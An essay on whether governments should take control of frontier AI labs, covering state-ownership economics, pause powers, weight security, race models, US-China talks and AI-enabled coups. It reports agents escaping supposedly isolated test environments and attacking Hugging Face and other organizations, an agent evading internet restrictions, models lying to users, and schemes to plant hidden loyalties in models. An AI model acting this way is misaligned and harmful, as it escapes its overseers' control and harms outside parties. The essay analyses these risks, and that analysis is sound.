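If full automation arrived, much of a lab's value would lie in its weights and data centers, and a government can seize or supply both. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that depends on 15 executives. A government has many ways to pressure 15 executives, so a patient government might wait for automation to weaken the staff's position and then take control with less damage. The last 50 researchers might still have judgment that no system could replace, but nobody inside the labs knows whether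 they would.

A government that wants control also takes a risk by waiting, because the first lab to automate its research might pull far ahead of everyone else, including the officials supposed to supervise it.

### What studies of state-owned firms found

Economists have compared state and private ownership for decades, mostly in older industries. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, followed nearly all the originally state-owned manufacturing firms in four formerly communist countries. They compared each firm with its own earlier trend, because governments may sell their best firms first. Majority privatization raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign investors brought larger gains of 18% to 35%.

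Ehrlich and colleagues (1994), in *Productivity Growth and Firm Ownership*, studied 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. They estimated that moving from full state to private ownership would eventually raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. Differences in competition may explain part of such gaps. Caves and Christensen (1980) compared Canada's two large railroads, which competed with each other, and found no evidence that the state-owned one was less efficient.

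If the Romanian result applied to a lab's research speed, a state lab would work about 13% more slowly than a private one. It would fall behind by nearly seven weeks a year and take more than four years to lose a seven-month lead. The lead disappears much sooner in jhallard's scenario because it assumes that essential people leave, which few studies of factories or airlines had to account for.

These estimates are only a rough guide, because most of the firms made established products and many were leaving state ownership rather than entering it. Evidence on invention is more relevant. Fang, Lerner and Wu (2017) found that Chinese state-owned firms patented more after privatization, especially in cities that protected intellectual property well. That result favors private labs, but patents are a poor measure of progress in an industry where firms keep their methods secret.

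### Three ways to organize a state lab

A government that owned a lab could run it as an agency staffed by civil servants, hire a contractor to operate it, or keep it as a company and leave its managers alone.

| Problem | Civil-service agency | Contractor-operated laboratory | Government-owned company, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying researchers | Federal pay limits apply unless Congress makes an exception | Higher pay, within limits on what the contractor can charge | Market pay, if Congress allows it |
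| Keeping managers and teams | Difficult | Easier, since the present managers can become the contractor | Easiest |
| Keeping customers and their feedback | Difficult | Possible only if the contract allows commercial sales | Yes |
| Paying for data centers | Annual budgets from Congress | Annual budgets from Congress | Sales and borrowing |
| Directing training and protecting the weights | Strong state control | Strong state control, through the contract | Weak state control |

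An agency would suit a small unit that tests models or adapts them for intelligence work, since its staff would not need to build the best model themselves. An agency would be the worst form for a frontier lab, because the lab would lose both its researchers and its customers.

The contractor form solves most of the staffing problem. Los Alamos has changed operators twice since 2006 without replacing its workforce. Pay would still be difficult, because in 2024 a contractor could generally charge the government no more than $646,000 for one employee's compensation. Agencies can make exceptions for scarce scientists and engineers. The contractor form also suits a lab that works only for the state better than one with thousands of business customers. If the state closed the commercial service, Congress would have to replace tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, and the lab would lose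 the feedback that helps train its models.

A state-owned company could keep its customers, pay scales and managers, so it has the best chance of staying at the frontier. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, funds itself from electricity sales, and its chief executive earned more than $10 million in fiscal year 2023. But state ownership also exposes a company to political interference. In August 2020 President Trump removed the authority's chairman and another director because it was outsourcing technology jobs to companies that employed foreign workers. He also complained about the chief executive's pay. The authority reversed the outsourcing within days. A state-owned AI lab, with more foreign researchers and far higher salaries, would give a president more reasons to intervene.

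## Whether state control would make frontier AI safer

Many supporters of state control would accept a slower or more expensive lab if it were safer. They worry that hostile states will steal a model's weights, that users will use a model to carry out attacks, and that developers will lose control of an AI system that pursues goals they did not intend.

State ownership and merging frontier development into a single project are separate changes. The US government could buy five labs and let them keep competing, or it could end the domestic race without buying any lab by allowing only one private company to train frontier models. Most safety arguments for a takeover are arguments for merging the labs. The arguments about secrecy and military aims mostly concern who runs them.

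### Competition and the power to pause

A lab that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 30-day government review would have taken up less than a fifth of the gap in 2023 but about three-fifths of it in 2026. Faster releases leave less room for delay, but they do not prove that labs test less, because each new model may be a smaller step.

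A merged project could pause development without losing ground to a domestic competitor. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a pause could work. The project would decide in advance which risks require a halt, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency stop. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of a new model. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before they reached the level that requires a pause, so leaders would have time to prepare.

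The best reply is that a government might not use these powers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if the US government merged the labs to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time might become politically harder, even with a larger lead.

Private labs paused some work in 2026, mostly after accidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust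 of India reported that OpenAI announced another pause in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

These pauses show that developers can stop despite competition. But they came after the accidents, and the first pause did not prevent another failure at OpenAI. A public project with the same engineers and tests might have made the same mistakes, since no rival forced OpenAI to misconfigure its isolation. Supporters of a merger can reply that engineers with more time would have checked the configuration.

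In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without owning the company. Lutnick said afterward that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. That would let the government slow the labs without owning them.

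### Profit and military goals

Schneier bases his case for national labs partly on how quickly frontier models lose value, which leaves developers little time to recover their costs. A lab without investors could wait, or work on safety problems that no customer pays to solve.

Governments also have deadlines and ambitions that can lead them to take risks. NASA, a public agency with no shareholders, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 although engineers at a contractor had warned that cold could make its seals fail. A state lab would probably also spend more of its effort on cyber operations and weapons than a private one would.

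Supporters of state control can fairly answer that armed forces have strong reasons to want weapons that obey orders, and that the military already uses private models. But a commercial lab can refuse a military task, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, while the managers of a state lab would have to follow orders or resign.

### Protecting the weights

The state has its clearest advantage in security. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, each of which should protect a lab against one more class of attacker.

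| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no company had reached security level 3 (SL3) in 2024. The three weakest classes of attacker could probably not use eight of the 38 methods of stealing model weights that RAND lists, but states could, so a lab that stops criminals may still lose its weights to an intelligence service.

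The government could help private labs close this gap. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group writing a technical standard, with more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers and national security leaders. Security Level 5 requires special buildings and hardware that take years to prepare, so the government could not reach it by taking over a lab in the middle of a crisis.

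RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A merged project would have fewer sites to defend, but it would also put every lab's methods in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. One well-placed spy could then learn what five labs had discovered separately.

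### Outside scrutiny and independent approaches

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that more researchers should be able to study advanced AI. "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction," he writes, citing medicine and aviation as fields that improved by correcting errors. He criticizes secretive private labs, but the argument applies more strongly to a classified project, whose staff could go to prison for telling outsiders about a flaw.

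The Hugging Face attack illustrates how outside scrutiny can bring an incident to light. The victim disclosed the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and independent investigators later published their findings. A state project might have classified the whole episode. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a secret test, which the public didn't learn about until 1986.

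Supporters of a state project can reply that private labs also decide what outsiders see, and that cleared inspectors could examine a public project more closely than any outsider now examines a company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds a protected channel for dissent that must resolve complaints, not just record them. These safeguards would help, but they depend on the government the inspectors are supposed to check.

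A single project might also pursue fewer ideas. Nobody knows which method, if any, will keep very capable AI systems under human control, so there is some value in having competing labs try different ones in case some fail. Hastings-Woodhouse would preserve this variety by giving each research agenda its own team. The teams would still share a budget and leaders, who could favor one approach.

Participants in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an online discussion of Forethought's paper, debated a possible precedent in nuclear fusion. One claimed that progress slowed drastically after supporters of large tokamaks, a type of reactor, won most of the public money for decades. Another replied that progress had to wait for better magnets and electronics. The case is suggestive at best, because we can't know how fusion research would have gone if the money had been spread more widely.

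### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about competition mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

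The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The equilibrium is the level of safety at which no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it now runs an extra risk, ε, in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when:

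*s* = μ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

If μ = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level *s* of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.2, so the team would gain 0.002. It would also lose 0.01 in the fifth of races it already wins, an average loss of 0.002, so it has no reason to change its safety level. The risk is 50% with two teams and zero with one.

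Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. The same values of μ and *e* give these risks:

| What each team knows | Five teams | Two teams | One team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 67% | Formula needs a rival |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | Formula needs a rival |

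The model puts the risk of disaster from a single team at zero because it treats cutting corners on safety as the only source of danger. A lone team wins however careful it is, so it has no reason to cut corners. A real project could also cause a disaster through an honest mistake, which the model leaves out.

Reducing enmity between teams can also lower the risk, without merging them. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Extra teams can even help when skill matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 5). If enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is then 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom wins a five-way race.

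### When the racers are states

If the United States merged its labs and China did the same, two teams would remain. With the settings in the table, the risk would be 50%, or 67% if spies kept each side informed about the other.

The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, while governments may hate losing to each other more than companies do. At μ = 1, if no team knows anyone's capability, the risk is 33% for three firms with an enmity of 0.5 and 50% for two states with an enmity of 1. But American firms are already racing against China, so this comparison counts against a merger only if the merger makes the two countries more hostile.

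Other assumptions also fail. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but some governments might feel that way in a war. They also assume that each team's capability is independent of the others', although states can steal weights and merged labs can pool their chips. The model's race ends with the first success, whereas a losing state might sabotage the leader's data centers.

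Unlike rival states, firms also have a government above them. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, one participant suggested adding a regulator. If a regulator could hold five firms to a safety level of 0.9, the risk would be 10%, much lower than for two unregulated states. This is a strong argument for trying regulation before a merger, provided that officials can measure safety well enough to enforce it.

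These percentages do not estimate the real danger, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI labs and no country has merged its labs. This reasoning can show what follows from stated assumptions and which facts would change the answer. It also refutes the general claim that fewer racers are always safer, but a government cannot use it to estimate how much risk a particular merger would remove.

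### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organization, concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging Western AGI projects would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights. Forethought adds that competition can improve safety when labs examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

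The main critic in the online discussion compares each new project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. Six projects, each with an independent 5% risk of failure, would have a 26% chance of at least one failure. A Forethought author replied that a single responsible lab might find a way to keep AI under control and share the method, or produce evidence that persuaded the others to change course. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

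The critic and the author disagree about whether a safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one. The critic thinks attack is much easier than defense, so one bad project could undo the work of several good ones. The author thinks that for the next few years one good project will help more than one bad project will hurt, but accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

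They also disagree about the risk of theft. The critic supposes that a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a merged project and a 33% chance of stealing those of each of three separate projects. The chance of at least one theft would then be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would have the same overall risk as the merged one only if the risk at each was about 21%. An author replied that the government needs security that is good enough, even if a single project would be somewhat safer, and expected that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. A merged project might also employ more people than the labs it replaced, which would give spies more targets.

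Part of the dispute is over what "centralization" means. The critic counts regulation as centralization if it is strict enough to decide who may train which models, while Forethought uses the term only for a single project that does all the initial large-scale training. By the critic's definition, some of Forethought's preferred outcomes are centralized. In a later exchange, after several companies had released models that lied to users, the author who favored several projects had become more worried about racing but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

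Researchers who think the danger is extreme, and who accept almost every safety argument against private competition, can still reject a state-led race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control as high both under a US national project and under light regulation of private labs. They expect a national project to reduce misuse but to increase the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian government, and they favor an international halt. Their ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

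Forethought considers how well either arrangement is carried out more important than the number of projects. One of its compromises is a central project that only trains and tests models, then gives private companies access to near-best versions to adapt and sell. Another keeps several labs but requires a central body to approve the training of any much more capable model. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project and expand only in light of the results. A pilot could give governments direct evidence about how well a joint project protects its model weights and whether its managers ever agree to stop.

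## Effects on allies, rivals and foreign investors

State control of a US lab affects people abroad, who have no say in it. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 required the same license for a Canadian programmer as for a Chinese one. Full control would raise harder questions for allies, rival governments and foreign investors in the labs.

### How a rival might respond

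According to Belfield, a state that expects to lose an AI race to another country's national project can accept that country's dominance, negotiate, or use coercion, which could range from espionage and cyberattacks to blockades and threats of military strikes. Belfield thinks a national project would frighten rivals more than a company would, because one leader could secretly order it to prepare a surprise attack. He therefore ranks national projects below private labs on avoiding hostility and keeping the peace, though these rankings are only his judgment.

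States have attacked rivals' weapons programs before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged centrifuges at Iran's state-run enrichment plant. Large AI data centers would be easy to find, and they depend on outside power. But China and the United States have nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not, so each would probably prefer theft or covert sabotage to an open strike on the other.

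A formal takeover might change a rival's view less than Belfield expects. According to Triolo in The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already doubt that American labs are independent of Washington, and American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Governments that already believe this would learn little from a change of ownership. A state project would affect them more if it stopped selling its models and publishing research, because they would then have to guess what it could do.

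There is little evidence so far that American control has prompted China to impose similar control. Before the Fable 5 restrictions, Beijing had already ordered Meta's purchase of Manus to be reversed and imposed its first travel limits on private-sector AI staff, mainly to keep technology and talent in China. The export rules it proposed in October may partly be a response to American controls, but they also continue this earlier policy.

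### Where the US-China talks stand

Supporters of state control reply that governments can make agreements that companies cannot, and the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing are a partial test of this claim. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade negotiations.

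On September 25 the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words, but wrote "AI" where the White House had written "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

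Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not launch major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more operations than the 2024 one but is much less definite.

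Officials scheduled the next dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit what any lab may train. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

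### What an agreement would require

Neither government owned a leading lab during these talks, so a country does not need to nationalize its labs before it can negotiate. Companies would still be poor substitutes for governments in negotiations. Anthropic cannot inspect DeepSeek or make promises about US export policy, and American labs that agreed among themselves to slow down could face antitrust claims.

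Governments may need more power over their labs to keep the promises they make, but for the incident channel they mainly need information. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have given Beijing a full warning before then. A legal duty to report incidents would help, and it would not require a change of ownership. The governments would also have to settle basic details, such as who will staff the channel and what should follow an alert. Their public statements cover neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

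A promise to stop large training runs would require the power to stop them, which a licensing law could provide. Each side would also want proof that the other had complied. Belfield describes several ways to get it, all of which depend on the fact that frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips:

- Inspectors could keep a register of chips and audit random samples.
- A chip could answer a coded signal, and the delay in its reply would give a rough measure of its distance, so inspectors could tell if someone had moved it to another continent.
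- Chips could refuse to start a large training run until every party to the agreement had approved it.

International inspectors already check private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a state can open its industry to inspection without owning it. The main weakness of Belfield's plan is that it relies on controlling the chip supply. China is building its own chips, and Beijing would have to accept the same devices in them.

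Human control of weapons would be much harder to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved a strike but could not tell whether the officer had considered it or just accepted the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

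State ownership could make verification harder, because a secret national project could hide a training run more easily than a company that must report its spending to shareholders.

### Allies that depend on American models

An ally that Washington cuts off may build its own technology, as Britain did with nuclear weapons. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation between the two countries. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The American law was only one cause, because Britain also wanted a bomb for status and defense. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958.

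There is less evidence on AI. Triolo predicts in The Cairo Review that the Fable 5 episode will push foreign governments and companies toward Chinese open models, because anyone can download their weights and Washington cannot withdraw them. He gives no example of a buyer that switched. One customer with staff in Canada sued the Commerce Department, but a suit to restore access is not evidence of switching suppliers. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, too short for most governments to change a contract, so the lack of examples is weak evidence of what a longer cutoff would do.

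The Pentagon's action against Anthropic gave allies less reason to react because it did not cut off foreign customers. Hegseth's wider ban might have affected foreign arms makers that sell to the US military, but a judge blocked it within a month.

Some allied spending that looks like a reaction to the two disputes began before them. The British government, for example, announced its £500 million program for domestic AI in 2025. The International Criminal Court in The Hague is a clearer case of an institution leaving an American supplier, though it doesn't involve AI. The court reportedly decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, after Washington imposed sanctions on its prosecutor.

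The Netherlands has pushed back over chips rather than models. In 2026 its foreign minister rejected an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China and insisted that export controls are a Dutch decision. Elbalad News, an Arabic-language site relaying the South China Morning Post, also reports that he and his Chinese counterpart jointly called for international rules on military AI. The dispute matters for American labs because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need.

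China is offering an alternative. President Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. But it would still depend on China for better versions, and Beijing's proposed export rules would give officials a say over those.

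### What foreign shareholders could claim

Foreign investors own significant stakes in the US labs. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI. Singapore's GIC, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and South Korea's SK Telecom have invested in Anthropic. The Fifth Amendment protects these investors largely as it protects Americans. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the US government owed compensation to a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts it had taken. Owners from an enemy country in a declared war lose most of this protection.

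An investment treaty may offer a second route. US treaties generally allow a government to expropriate a foreign investment, which can include shares, only if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows fair procedures and promptly pays fair market value. Many treaties also let investors take their claims to international arbitrators, who can award money but cannot force the United States to give a lab back. An investor's possible claims depend on its nationality.

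| Home country | Main agreement with the United States | Who can bring a case | If Washington claims a security reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Free trade agreement, in force since 2012 | The investor | Arbitrators must accept the claim |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | The investor | Each government judges its own security needs |
| Japan | Friendship treaty of 1953 | Japan's government, at the International Court of Justice | The court could review the claim |
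| Britain, China, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No modern investment treaty | The investor, in US courts only | US law applies |

The treaties therefore protect investors least in a takeover on national security grounds, which is the most likely kind. The Japanese treaty has a stricter security clause. In 2003 the International Court of Justice examined a similar clause in a treaty between the United States and Iran and rejected the US claim that security had justified its attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

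Milder forms of control would give investors even less to claim. Recent US treaties provide that ordinary, nondiscriminatory regulation rarely counts as expropriation, so a licensing rule probably would not. Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the large labs' stock would be harder to classify, because it is formally a tax. A Korean investor with 1% of Anthropic, worth about $20 billion at the company's $2 trillion opening value, would be left with about 0.5%, or $10 billion. Before the investor could argue that this was expropriation, the two countries' tax authorities would have 180 days to consider the question, and the claim would end if they agreed that it was not.

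Foreign investors might lose their shares even if the government paid in full. Companies that do classified work must limit the influence of foreign owners, so a lab whose entire research program became secret might have to restrict or buy out its foreign shareholders. Fear of a forced sale could discourage foreign funds from investing beforehand, which would matter to labs that still need outside money for data centers.

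Americans who invest in Chinese AI companies have no investment treaty to rely on. Those who buy Alibaba's New York-listed shares own part of a Cayman Islands company, which controls some of its licensed Chinese businesses through contracts rather than ownership. If Beijing took over those businesses, the investors might be left with shares that had lost much of their value.

### Labs that work in two countries

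Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and many researchers in California. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab now belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. The British and American governments could both claim some control over the lab, but their powers differ.

Washington has the stronger legal hold on the company. If it took control of Alphabet's shares, it would also control the companies Alphabet owns, and English courts would probably accept this. In 1986 the House of Lords let an English sherry company sue to recover its trademarks even though Spain had expropriated its Spanish parent. Washington could also cut the London staff off from their work without taking any shares. A letter like the one that restricted Fable 5 could forbid Google to give foreign nationals access to a model, including those who built it.

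The British government has more power over what happens in Britain. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, it can review and block some acquisitions of companies or technology. In 2022 it used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Parliament can also act quickly against a foreign owner. In April 2025 it passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, then owned by the Chinese company Jingye, and keep its blast furnaces running. A similar law could let ministers direct DeepMind's British operations, but it could not force Google in California to keep supplying computing power, and British staff could resign.

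The American and British governments could give Google DeepMind conflicting orders. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered Dresser France, which belonged to a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway. The subsidiary complied, and the United States cut it off from American goods and technology until the dispute ended that November. France won because the compressors were on its territory. Britain would be in a weaker position, because model weights can be stored on servers in several countries and a parent company can revoke its subsidiary's access within minutes.

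### A US-led allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The allies could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. He bases it mainly on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies paid toward development and gained access to the aircraft and a chance to win subcontracts. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train a model as a pilot. If that went well, it would buy more chips and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

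Belfield expects the United States to benefit too. Allies could share costs that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars and provide things it needs, including Taiwan's chip factories, ASML's machines and cheap electricity from Canada and Scandinavia. Companies could keep earning profits, so the government would avoid buying them for trillions of dollars or fighting them in court. A secret attack would also be harder to plan in a project with many members, and the project could show rivals some of the test results it already had to share among those members.

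The proposal has some serious weaknesses.

Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and to consult its partners, who could object or leave. The data centers would be in the United States, under American security. Allies would therefore pay for access that a president could still restrict. Turkey, for example, was a paying partner in the F-35 program and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States expelled it in 2019 after it bought a Russian air defense system. Allies would be safer if they held copies of the weights on their own territory, but the US government might refuse this.

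More members would give spies more targets. Belfield replies that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies. But a model's weights would be more valuable than most intelligence reports, and a single theft could give the thief the whole system.

Belfield wants the partnership to have a clear lead over China so that it has time to work carefully. Beijing might find a unified bloc with such a lead more threatening than several competing American companies, even if the bloc had no plans to attack.

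Belfield ranks the allied project last on feasibility, behind private and national ones. The multinational F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and frontier models can become outdated within months. Some allies might also prefer to work without the United States. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, which could have become the core of a separate project. Belfield thinks such a project would be a poor second choice for allies in East Asia, which rely on the United States for their defense against China. Their dependence also weakens their threat to leave the partnership, which is their main protection in his proposal against American decisions they oppose.

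## Concentration of power and safeguards under state control

Forethought tentatively opposes merging the Western labs, mainly because a single project would hold too much power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst case, in which a small group, or even one person, uses AI to take over a country. They think heads of state, military officials and company executives could all attempt this, so the danger applies to private labs as well as state ones.

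### The people a ruler needs

Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders and on workers to keep the economy running. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because some troops refused to attack the Russian parliament.

A few battalions can be enough for a coup if the plotters keep other units from intervening, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They mean systems much more capable than those of 2026 that would outperform the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy and could control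 robots that replace troops.

### Loyalty to one leader

A developer can train an AI system to obey a particular person. Davidson and colleagues doubt that a democracy would openly buy an army built for a coup, but they think it could acquire one by rushing. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival quickly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots would obey an illegal order from the head of state.

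State control makes this danger worse. A president already commands the armed forces and has a respectable reason to demand obedient AI systems. A private lab can at least refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend contract terms that restrict how officials use AI, and note that a government cannot change such terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this idea a year later. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon blacklisted the company and found other suppliers. Contract terms are therefore a weak protection unless most leading labs insist on them.

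A company executive could also build a workforce of obedient AI systems but would not command an army. The greater risk is that the executive would use those systems to tamper with models the government later buys.

### Hidden loyalties

A model could appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI could order those systems to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the military might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but Davidson and colleagues say this deception is still basic and easy to detect.

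Auditors' ability to detect a hidden objective in a model depends on their access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers planted such an objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Real plotters would probably hide an objective better than researchers testing a method.

State control could reduce this danger because officials could demand the access that companies now refuse to outside auditors. An inspection law would give them that access without a takeover. A merger of the labs would increase the danger, since nobody outside the merged project would understand its models well enough to check them. Auditors might even have to use AI tools that the project had built.

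Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with Project Prometheus, a fictional program that the government owns but does not control. Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him, builds the same loyalty into the military's robots, and uses them to depose the president.

### Exclusive access

A small group might not need loyal robots to seize power if it alone had the best models. It could use the models to break into military systems, find legal loopholes or run a far more effective election campaign than its opponents. It could also design and build weapons in secret, because there would be no human engineers to report it.

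Competition gives private labs a reason to sell their best models, which a single project without rivals would lack. Forethought adds that a government would work more closely with one project than with five, because a president has limited attention. A merger would therefore give the same few people control of both the best models and the powers of the state.

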